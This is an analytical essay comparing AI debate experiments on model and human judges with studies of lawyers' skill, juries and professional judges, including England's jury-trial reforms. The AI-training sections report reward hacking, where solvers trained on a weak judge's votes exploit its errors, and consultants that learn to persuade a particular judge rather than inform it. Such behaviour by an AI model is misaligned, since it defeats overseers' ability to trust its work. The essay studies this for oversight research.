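Among large models judging alone without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

People gained more from debate than these models did, but the models were all still far more accurate. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so debate had few errors to correct and many right answers it could turn into wrong ones. This may fully explain why the models gained less.

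Carro and colleagues tried to get around it by instructing models to believe the false general claim. The models then started out wrong most of the time, and debate again had mixed effects. Accuracy rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18% to 27% for GPT-4o, but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2. In the main experiment, accuracy among people who started with the false claim had risen from 20% to 44%. The instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may therefore have been playing its assigned part well, rather than being honestly mistaken as a person would be.

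Another possibility is that debate helps mainly by giving judges information they lack. Carro and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits the large gains in experiments that hid the source text from judges. But Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from their model judges, and some still improved when the critic was better than they were at recognising a correct solution. Carro and colleagues didn't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 could answer their questions alone, so it is unclear whether the debaters knew anything that the stronger model judges did not.

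Some of the weaker models favored whichever argument they read first. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Much of their apparent loss from debate therefore came from this preference. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such preference, so its decline must have another cause, unless it was chance. The model may have been too close to the debaters in ability, or unused to judging debates.

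The difference between people and models may not be general. After the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time as a judge, almost exactly as often as people. When Rahman and colleagues gave it the background and beliefs of their human judges to imitate, it was right up to 78.5% of the time. These are final accuracies, so they don't separate the effect of the debates from the accuracy the model would have had without them. A fairer comparison would use facts too recent to be in the judge models' training data, so that neither people nor models would start with the answer.

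## Does more skilled advocacy help or mislead a weak judge?

As AI improves, debaters will become more skilled while their human judges stay about as able as they are now. Judges can only pick the case that convinces them, so they reward debaters both for getting better at finding evidence, which makes judging easier, and for getting better at sounding right, which makes it harder.

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. But they did not train their debaters to win.

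### Training debaters to win

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate the QuALITY stories. An earlier attempt to train debaters, using Anthropic's Claude, had not made judges significantly more accurate.

The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that could not read the story. The standard model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it on human verdicts from earlier experiments, then left it unchanged.

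The debater practised against a copy of itself. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, averaged over the debates that contained the speech. Training then pushed the model towards the speech with the higher score. For two speeches with scores *C*₀ and *C*₁, the model's target was to prefer the first with probability

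1 / (1 + e^(−7(*C*₀ − *C*₁)))

If two speeches score 80% and 60%, the model is trained to prefer the first about 80% of the time. If they score 61% and 60%, the target is only 52%, so the model learns little from speeches that did about equally well. These targets do not depend on the correct answers to the questions.

The trained debater won 82.5% of its matches against the version from before this practice. When each version debated a copy of itself on 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debater, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge accepted its answer about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but became no more accurate.

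After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the second change was barely statistically significant. A consultant has no opponent whose quotations would make its unsupported claims look weak. GPT-4o, used as a judge without special training, agreed almost perfectly with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but much less about consultants (0.51). The consultant had apparently learned, in part, what persuaded that particular judge.

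Four points is a small gain for such a large improvement in debating, but it held up on difficult questions. When Arnesen and colleagues let the debater choose which answer to defend before it had practiced, it chose the wrong one 34% of the time. Judges were right on about 66% of those questions after a debate, and trained debaters improved judges' accuracy there too.

The judge in this experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, was weak only in that it couldn't see the story. It was a much more capable model than the debaters, so the result provides little evidence about judges who can't follow a skilled debater's reasoning.

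### Hearing both sides without a reply

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each side can respond to the other. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two formats in which two consultants argue for opposing answers without seeing what the other wrote. The table gives the judge's accuracy, averaged over debaters and consultants from different stages of training.

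| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points remained when the debaters couldn't reply to each other. The other two may have arisen because the consultants had trained without an opponent and quoted less, rather than because debaters could reply. If replies don't help, that would also explain why judges were no more accurate when debaters had a second turn, which was their first chance to reply.

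This is closer to Milgrom and Roberts's account of competition, in which each side reveals what the other would hide, than to Irving and colleagues' hope that one debater would expose the flaw in the other's argument. A comparable trial would let both sides present their evidence but ban cross-examination. However, Llama 3 8B is a small model and may have been bad at rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to answer each other properly or the judge ignored good answers.

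Replies may matter more when debaters dispute a mistake in reasoning than when they dispute which passages exist. In the programming debates run by Elasky and colleagues, a single criticism was usually enough to help, but it was a reply to a particular solution. The judge would not have learned where that solution failed from a second program written independently.

### Training against a weaker judge

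In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on competition-style mathematics problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

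The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver on the same judge's votes without a critic, a common method when no answer key exists. They trained another solver with an automatic answer checker in place of the judge, to show roughly how much the model could improve.

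They wanted to know whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They measured it by how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *b* the wrong ones it rejects, *c* the wrong ones it accepts, and *d* the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A falling score during training indicates reward hacking.

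Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, for a score of 0.63. If the solver then learns to get 25 of the wrong solutions accepted, the share of solutions that earn a reward rises from 75% to 90%, but the judge's score falls to 0.15. Someone who watched only the rewards would think training was going well.

That is roughly what happened without a critic. Rewards kept rising while the judge's score steadily fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, slightly higher than the 72.6% reached without a critic but below the 77.3% reached with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge.

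The two-point difference in peak accuracy rests on only three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice because, without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

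Letting the solver reply to the criticism made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the researchers handicapped the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Training with the handicapped judge and both a criticism and a reply produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a criticism alone. Replies may therefore be more useful to judges who cannot work out the answer themselves, which would help to explain why the much more capable judge of the QuALITY debates gained so little from them.

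### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to accept it

The rewards shaped the debaters' behaviour more than their instructions did. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy still peaked at a similar level during training, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it got no reward when the judge accepted the solution.

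In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the answer key, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind, which would also limit how much a more knowledgeable critic could help it.

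Trained debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues expect this to happen unless the rules limit it. In their early tests, the critic soon won almost every debate, so they capped criticisms at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the contest balanced but may have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes fully. They cite a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate even as exploitation of the judge got worse, so an improving solver does not prove that the judge is still reliable.

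### When lawyers differ in skill

In both experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model. Opposing lawyers are rarely so evenly matched, and a lawyer's effect on the outcome is hard to measure because good lawyers may attract stronger cases. A few courts have avoided that problem by assigning lawyers to cases more or less at random.

From 1993, Philadelphia's courts assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the city's public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers chosen by a professional judge. The public defenders worked on salary in teams of two, with investigators. The private lawyers received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) compared the results for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. They estimated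 that having a public defender reduced the chance of a murder conviction by 19%, the chance of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%.

Many defendants changed lawyers after the first assignment, and those who did may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared defendants by their first assignment. Life sentences went to 26.2% of those first assigned a private lawyer and 19.5% of those first assigned a public defender. The first assignment changed who represented the defendant in about 44% of cases, so they divided the 6.7-point difference by 0.44. By this estimate, having a public defender instead of a private lawyer lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 15 percentage points, or 16 after adjusting for the details of the cases.

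The estimate for murder convictions is much less certain. The same calculation gives a reduction of only five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The reduction reaches 11 points (the 19% above) only after the adjustments. About 80% of defendants were convicted of at least one charge with either kind of lawyer.

Persuasion at trial explains at most part of this. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many avoided a murder conviction by admitting to a lesser charge. About a quarter of defendants gave up their right to a jury, whichever kind of lawyer they had. The study does not compare bench trials with jury trials, so it can't show whether a skilled lawyer sways juries more than they sway professional judges.

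Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* compared people charged in the same case in San Francisco, so the crime and much of the evidence were the same. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of sentences by 10%.

Lawyers in the same office also get different results. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 11,866 felony cases that the Las Vegas public defender's office randomly assigned to 76 lawyers. Of the defendants, 39% went to jail or prison. The rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer near the top of the office (the 90th percentile) than for clients of one near the bottom (the 10th). Some of that gap may be luck, since each lawyer had only about 156 cases on average, but the differences were too large to be luck alone. An extra ten years of experience shortened the average sentence by 17%, while the ranking of a lawyer's law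 school made no clear difference. Again, this is mostly evidence about negotiation, because far fewer than 5% of the cases went to trial.

However, experience is not a reliable sign of skill. *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) studied less serious cases in Travis County, Texas, where private lawyers took cases in rotation. Getting a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised a defendant's chance of a dismissal by six percentage points, but the better lawyers there were less experienced.

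None of these studies could check who was guilty. But random assignment gives each lawyer a similar mix of guilty and innocent clients, so if results depended only on the facts, they should be about the same for every lawyer. The Philadelphia figures don't show whether the public defenders saved people from undeserved life sentences or won guilty clients more lenient treatment than the law intended.

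### What changes when the advocates are copies

Critics of party-led trials worry that the side with more money can win with a worse case. AI debate's design avoids this almost incidentally because, as Quanta Magazine describes it, the question goes to two similar copies of one strong model. OpenAI proposed training them by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Neither copy can hire a better investigator or spend longer preparing than the other. In the example with ten documents, the judge went wrong because one side's lawyers found only half of the evidence in their favour. Two copies with the same access to the evidence should be about equally good at finding it.

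The debate experiments measure the effect of both sides improving together, while the court studies measure the effect of changing one side's lawyer while the opposition stays much the same. Better debaters on both sides can therefore make a judge more accurate even if a better lawyer on one side makes a court less accurate. Consultancy is the most unequal case because only one answer has an advocate, and there greater skill either misled the judge or had no effect on accuracy.

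The Elo ratings that Khan and colleagues used give a rough idea of how large a skill gap a judge could tolerate. If a judge is right 77% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, having the correct answer is worth about as much as a 210-point lead. The judge would then be right only half the time if the dishonest debater were rated 210 points higher than the honest one, and about 25% of the time if the gap were 400 points. This assumes that the advantages of skill and truth add up, which may not hold in real debates. A 210-point gap is not remarkable, since Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 debaters were 201 points apart.

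Using copies of one model doesn't guarantee an even contest, either. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, yet the critic dominated until they limited how much it could write. Two copies may also overlook the same evidence, whereas a lawyer from another firm might notice what the first lawyer missed.

The debate results are therefore a poor guide to trials in which one side can afford much better lawyers. Researchers could test unequal debates by pairing a strong debater with a weak one and choosing at random which one defends the correct answer. They already hold debates like this to calculate Elo ratings, so they could start by checking how often the judge was right.

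## Are professional judges more accurate than juries?

There is usually no independent way to check whether a court's verdict was correct. DNA tests have exposed some wrongful convictions, even in death penalty cases, but most crimes leave no such evidence, and the exposed cases are too unusual to show how often juries go wrong in ordinary trials. Comparing the outcomes of jury trials and bench trials doesn't show which is more accurate either, because defendants who can choose will often pick the one where they expect better treatment, so juries and judges decide different sorts of cases.

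Most studies measure judge-jury agreement, the share of jury trials in which the presiding professional judge would have given the same verdict as the jury. But the judge and jury can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is right.

### How often do they agree?

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries had heard in the 1950s. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 serious criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judges were asked on a questionnaire for their own verdict before the jury returned, so that the jury's decision would not influence them. The table counts half of the trials with a hung jury (one that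 could not reach a verdict) as convictions and half as acquittals.

| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| **Agreement** | **78%** | **75%** |

The difference between the two agreement rates is small enough to be due to chance, even though the trials were almost 50 years apart and juries became much more representative of the public in that time.

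Agreement of 78% is less impressive than it sounds. Juries in the 1950s convicted 67% of defendants, so a judge who slept through every trial and always voted to convict would have agreed with them 67% of the time. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) corrects for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often a judge and a jury would agree if each kept its own conviction rate but chose which defendants to convict at random. Excluding hung juries, observed agreement is 80% for the 1950s trials and 77% for the later ones, and chance agreement is 62% for both. Kappa is therefore 0.47 and 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Spencer cites a standard guide that rates such values as fair to poor.

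Agreement also varied more between places than between decades. It was 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. The Bronx's lower rate may come from the mix of cases that reach trial rather than from how its juries judge them. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers will take that into account when deciding which cases to settle by a guilty plea, and this will change the mix.

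Another weakness of the judges' answers is that they were hypothetical. A judge might hesitate more over a real verdict that could send someone to prison.

### Which way do they disagree?

When judge and jury disagreed, the judge was usually the one who would have convicted. In the later study, judges would have convicted 81% of defendants, while juries convicted 68%. Phoenix was an exception. Juries there convicted six people whom the judge would have acquitted and acquitted only three whom the judge would have convicted, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

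Kalven and Zeisel attributed most disagreements to four causes: juries interpreted reasonable doubt differently, weighed the evidence differently, felt sympathy or dislike for the defendant, or disagreed with the law. They thought these factors mattered mainly when the evidence was close, and that juries rarely misunderstood the evidence. But they relied solely on the judges' opinions of what had influenced the jurors.

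Eisenberg and colleagues also had questionnaires from more than 3,600 jurors. Judges and jurors separately rated the evidence in each case on a seven-point scale, from strongly favouring the defence to strongly favouring the prosecution. The table groups these ratings into weak, medium and strong evidence of guilt.

| Evidence of guilt | Whose rating | Trials | Judge would convict, jury acquitted | Judge would acquit, jury convicted |
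|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Judge's | 26 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak | Jury's | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Medium | Judge's | 149 | 35 | 10 |
| Medium | Jury's | 149 | 37 | 10 |
| Strong | Judge's | 113 | 15 | 1 |
| Strong | Jury's | 97 | 2 | 3 |

The medium cases are the most informative because the result is the same whichever rating is used, with judges much more willing than juries to convict. The weak and strong cases are harder to interpret because sorting cases by one side's opinion partly determines what the disagreements will look like. A judge who calls the evidence weak will seldom want to convict, so most disagreements in that row must be cases where the jury convicted and the judge would have acquitted. The same applies when juries rate the evidence.

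The lawyers' ratings avoid this problem because they did not decide the case. When Eisenberg and colleagues used the prosecutors' or defence lawyers' ratings instead, judges were still more likely to convict in nearly every analysis. Having the judge decide rather than the jury raised the chance of conviction by at least 12%, after allowing for the jurors' backgrounds, the charge and the city.

Confusion does not seem to explain the gap. If juries went wrong because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often in complicated cases. Yet they agreed in 76% of cases whose evidence the judge rated as simple and 81% of those of medium complexity. Agreement was only 54% in the most complex cases, but there were just 13 of them, so there is very little evidence on highly complex trials, including those that depend on scientific testimony. Complicated law made little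 difference, with agreement at 78% in the legally simplest cases and 72% in the most difficult.

### What does 78% agreement imply about accuracy?

Suppose that the judge and the jury are each right with probability *p*, and that one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong. On a two-way verdict they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.78

which gives *p* ≈ 0.87. (The equation has a second solution, 0.13, in which both are nearly always wrong. Agreement by itself can't rule this out.)

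Independence is a generous assumption. A lying witness who convinces the judge will probably convince the jury too. Without it, the agreement rate gives only an upper limit. In the 22% of trials where the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Even if they are right every time they agree, their average accuracy can't be higher than

0.78 + 0.22 / 2 = 0.89

That average would also fit a judge who is always right and a jury that is right 78% of the time, or the reverse. If both reach the same wrong verdict in another 10% of trials, the average falls to 79% while the agreement rate stays the same.

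Spencer uses a more general version of the first equation. If the jury is right with probability *j* and the judge with probability *k*, then

agreement = *jk* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *k*) + *c*

where *c* is the extra agreement that comes from seeing the same evidence and finding the same cases hard. Setting *j* equal to *k* and *c* to zero, he estimates that juries were right in 87% of the 2000–2001 trials and 89% of the 1950s ones. (These use the agreement rates without hung juries, so it is a coincidence that the second figure matches the limit above.)

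Spencer argues that these estimates are probably too high. The figure for 2000–2001 drops from 87% to 82% if *c* is 0.065, or if judges are ten points more accurate than juries. But it rises to 92% if juries are ten points more accurate than judges. The claim that juries are right at most 87% of the time therefore assumes that judges are at least as accurate as juries, so it can't also be evidence that judges are better. Spencer thinks the assumption is plausible because judges have more experience, know more law and may see more of the evidence.

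### Estimating two kinds of mistake

To compare judges and juries directly, Spencer used their ratings of the evidence as well as their verdicts. He assumed that every case has a correct verdict that nobody observes, and treated the judge's and jury's verdicts and ratings as four clues to it. His model estimates the share of guilty defendants and the error rates that best reproduce how often each combination of clues occurred.

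In the two versions that fit the data well, juries were right 83% to 85% of the time and judges 87% to 88%. This difference of two to five points is smaller than its margin of error. They differed more in the types of mistake they made. In the simpler version, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty, and judges would have convicted 37%. Juries acquitted 14% of the guilty, and judges would have acquitted 2%. The model estimates that 28% of the defendants were not guilty. For 100 defendants, this works out roughly as follows.

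| | Jury | Professional judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty but convicted | 7 | 10 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 10 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 17 | 12 |

By these estimates, judges make fewer mistakes overall, but juries wrongly convict fewer people. The difference in wrongful convictions could be due to chance.

The model's largest weakness is its assumption that the judge's and jury's verdicts are independent given the correct verdict and the ratings. When convincing but false evidence misleads both, the model counts their shared mistake as a correct verdict. Its results also depend heavily on how it is specified. Spencer rejected a version in which verdicts depended on the truth only through the strength of the evidence. That version implied that 94% of the defendants were not guilty. Gastwirth and Sinclair, who had earlier analyzed the 1950s trials under different assumptions, estimated that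 judges were more accurate than juries by 17 percentage points in burglary cases and 15 in car thefts.

It isn't certain what "correct" means here. Spencer distinguishes the verdict that someone who knew everything would give from the verdict that the law requires on the evidence presented. The model only finds the hidden category that best explains the pattern of verdicts and ratings, which could be either of these or a mixture. Spencer warns against applying the numbers to other trials, because the four courts were not a random sample, and says the results justify only further research.

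### Is the jury less accurate, or does it want more proof?

Someone who acquits more often may weigh evidence just as well but require more of it to convict. For example, if a judge convicts above an 85% probability of guilt and a jury above 90%, they will reach opposite verdicts when both think a defendant is 88% likely to be guilty.

Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful conviction is *n* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the fact-finder does least harm by convicting only when the probability of guilt is above

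*n* / (*n* + 1)

With *n* = 1 this is 50%, the threshold a debate judge uses when picking the likelier answer. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which suggests *n* = 10 and a threshold of 91%.

The same weighting can reverse the ranking in Spencer's estimates. If every mistake counts equally, the judge does better, with 12 mistakes to the jury's 17. If a wrongful conviction counts as more than about two and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury does better. At Blackstone's ratio, the jury's weighted total is about 80 and the judge's is about 105. Comparing only overall accuracy therefore leaves out the much greater weight that criminal courts give to avoiding wrongful convictions.

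Eisenberg and colleagues think that judges and juries differ mostly because juries need stronger evidence to convict. When judges rated the evidence at the midpoint of their scale, they would have convicted about 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. When judges rated it one step more favourable to the prosecution, the figures rose to over 90% for judges and nearly 80% for juries.

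A higher threshold can't be the whole explanation. If juries assessed every case as judges do and only demanded more proof, they would never convict anyone whom the judge would acquit. They did so in 3% of the 1950s trials and 6% of the later ones. If ordinary differences of opinion about the evidence go equally often in both directions, they would explain disagreements in 6% of the 1950s trials and 12% of the later ones. That leaves 16% and 13% for the higher threshold and anything else that makes juries more lenient, which could include sympathy for the defendant, the need for many people to agree, or damaging evidence that the judge knew about and had kept from the jury.

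Judges and juries also put the evidence in the same category (weak, medium or strong) only 56% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from using the scale differently. A judge can compare a case with many earlier trials, while most jurors have few or none to draw on. Judges would have convicted in about a quarter of the cases where they rated the evidence of guilt as weak, which makes sense only if they meant weak compared with other cases that prosecutors choose to take to trial.

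Experiments on thresholds suggest the opposite. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Simon and Mahan asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express the legal standards as probabilities. For proof beyond a reasonable doubt, judges required 89% and jurors 79%. For the ordinary civil standard, judges required 61% and jurors 77%. Jurors who applied these numbers would convict more readily than judges, and would require almost the same certainty in criminal and civil cases. But 25 jurors is a small sample, and people may be bad at expressing doubt as a percentage even if they apply it sensibly. Verdicts in real trials are better evidence of how juries behave, although they can't show why.

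### Training and reasons, or fresh eyes and independence?

Since the accuracy estimates do not settle the question, much depends on the other arguments for each fact-finder.

Professional judges have legal training and have heard many witnesses. They know what a typical burglary case looks like and can tell when one is unusual. In a bench trial they can also give reasons for the verdict. A judge who has to explain why one witness was more believable than another may notice a gap in their own reasoning, and an appeal court can check the explanation. An English jury says only "guilty" or "not guilty", so its verdict doesn't show whether it misunderstood the evidence.

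Experience is a weak argument for judges' accuracy because they rarely find out whether they were right. Long experience may make a judge faster and more confident without making them much better at spotting a liar. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a judge who wrongly convicts someone may never hear about it, and appeals catch only some errors.

Experience can also make judges too suspicious. A judge who has heard the same excuse from hundreds of guilty defendants may not listen closely when an innocent one gives it, while jurors are hearing it for the first time. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries were more inclined than judges to believe the defendant. This could reflect open-mindedness, gullibility or, as they acknowledged, juries' higher threshold for conviction.

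Jurors bring knowledge that a professional judge may lack. For example, whether a text message was a threat or a joke depends on how people of a certain age and background talk to one another. Judges come from a much narrower part of society than jurors do, so they are more likely to share the same blind spots. This argument for the accuracy of juries applies only to cases that depend on such knowledge, and has little bearing on how to read a company's accounts.

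A different kind of argument for juries is that they are independent of the state. The state pays the judge and also brings the prosecution, whereas jurors return to their ordinary lives after the trial. In a text on UK Parliament's website, one critic of the recent English reforms warned that judges who try cases alone may face greater danger, especially when the crimes attract media attention. A jury spreads responsibility for the verdict across 12 people and gives a threatened or ambitious judge less opportunity to affect the result.

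The Jury Alliance, a British campaign, goes further and describes juries as a check on government because "no jury will convict someone under an unjust law". That claim is too strong, since juries have convicted people under many laws now regarded as unjust. The argument also has little to do with accuracy. A jury that acquits someone because it dislikes the law has reached the wrong verdict by both of Spencer's definitions. Supporters of juries would answer that this power is worth some mistakes, which a study of error rates can't refute.

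People also have to accept verdicts. In June 2026, the British Parliament's Justice Committee warned that removing defendants' right to choose a jury trial could increase mistrust of the courts among black people. Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations* reported that in 2022, 26% of black defendants chose trial in the Crown Court, where juries sit, compared with 15% of white defendants. These choices suggest that a change could damage trust even if the number of mistakes stayed the same, though they don't prove that juries treat black defendants more fairly.

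### The dispute in England and Wales

The most recent large attempt to replace juries with professional judges began as a response to a growing backlog of cases. The British government asked Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to review the criminal courts. According to JUSTICE, a law-reform charity that opposes restricting jury trials, his review recommended replacing the jury with a judge and two magistrates in cases with a likely sentence of three years or less. The review also recommended trial by a judge alone in some serious and complex cases, such as some frauds.

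The Courts and Tribunals Bill of February 2026 went further. It would have created a "Bench Division" of the Crown Court, in which a judge sitting alone tried cases up to the same three-year limit. The bill dropped the two magistrates Leveson had proposed, who would have kept some lay people on the panel and could have outvoted the judge if votes counted equally.

The government's main argument was speed. David Lammy, then the Justice Secretary, opened the Commons debate in March by describing the "silence of waiting" in the courts (Westminster Brief, *Courts and Tribunals Bill*, 2026). Lord Burnett, a former head of the judiciary, told MPs that "the time saving will be enormous" if a new kind of court tried the less serious cases (Hansard, 2026). Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said that jury service should be fair and proportionate for jurors too, and that not all of them have a good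 experience of it (Parallel Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Fifth sitting) Debate*, 2026).

Opponents disputed both the diagnosis and the scale of the change. The Green MP Siân Berry cited the government's own assessment that the bill would halve the number of jury trials (*Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Justice Committee concluded that the government should have published firmer evidence that trials without juries save time, according to *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* (Scottish Legal News).

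The government dropped the Bench Division in October, even though the Crown Court's backlog had reached a record of nearly 81,000 cases, almost a third of which had been waiting for at least a year. The Ministry of Justice said that it had heard "the strength of feeling". According to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), the bill passed the Commons on 13 October. By 1 December it had reached its report stage, the last detailed debate in the Lords, but had not yet become law.

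The revised bill still reduces the role of juries in two ways. First, courts, rather than defendants, will decide where to hear offences that either magistrates or the Crown Court can try, such as theft. Many defendants who would have chosen a jury will instead face magistrates. For them the change is mainly from a jury to a much smaller group of lay people, so the studies of professional judges have little bearing on it. The change also depends on recruiting enough volunteers. The government wants 21,000 magistrates by 2029, up from about 15,000 in 2025, a target the Justice Committee called unrealistic.

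The second is the exception for long, technical fraud cases. Complexity is the most intuitive reason to prefer a professional judge, but the agreement studies are weakest on complex cases. The 13 trials that American judges rated as highly complex are far too few to show whether juries struggle with such cases, and none of the studies shows whether judges do better.

Apart from any effect on delay, the American results suggest that trying the less serious cases that the government has now left with juries before a judge alone would have led to more convictions, if English judges differ from juries as American judges do. The increase would have been greatest where the evidence was neither weak nor strong. Some of the additional people convicted would have been guilty and others innocent, but nobody knows in what proportion.

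## Can a fact-finder without expertise decide between experts?

Courts call an expert witness because the fact-finder lacks some specialised knowledge. In 1901, Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a judge, pointed out that when a second expert contradicts the first, jurors must choose between two statements, each resting on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". They lack the knowledge they would need to choose well.

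*Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) gives the recent example of lawsuits claiming that the weedkiller Roundup causes the cancer non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Both sides called scientists. Some juries found for the plaintiffs and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. Those verdicts don't necessarily conflict, since the plaintiffs' circumstances differed. But the professional judge in one of the trials could not settle the science either, and wrote afterwards that there was credible evidence on both sides.

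Hand wrote about juries, but a professional judge in a bench trial has the same problem. Saks (2023) calls it the "expert dilemma", and thinks fact-finders are fooling themselves if they try to solve it by asking which expert seems more credible.

In 1998, the legal philosopher Scott Brewer turned Hand's complaint into an argument about fairness. He argued that a court owes people good reasons for taking away their money or liberty, a requirement he called intellectual due process. Someone who can't tell which of two scientists is right may still pick the right one, but only by luck. He considered several ways for a non-expert to choose: assessing the science directly, looking for general faults in the reasoning, watching the witnesses' manner, and comparing their credentials. He concluded that none of them gives a non-expert good enough reasons when well-qualified scientists disagree. He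 proposed giving the decision to someone with both scientific competence and legal authority.

### Five signs for a novice

Goldman (2001) was less pessimistic in *Experts*. He asked whether novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves, and discussed five possible signs: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. A sign is useful only if the novice can assess it without already knowing the subject.

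Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes learn from how two experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't check any of the answers. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because lawyers coach their witnesses. Brewer had similarly argued that an expert's manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it. But an irrelevant reply full of technical terms can sound just like a rebuttal, and it may take some expertise to tell them apart.

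Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but the count can mislead if some of them are only repeating others. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert accepts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. That expert's support makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true. A second expert's support multiplies those odds by

P(*Y* | *X*, claim true) / P(*Y* | *X*, claim false)

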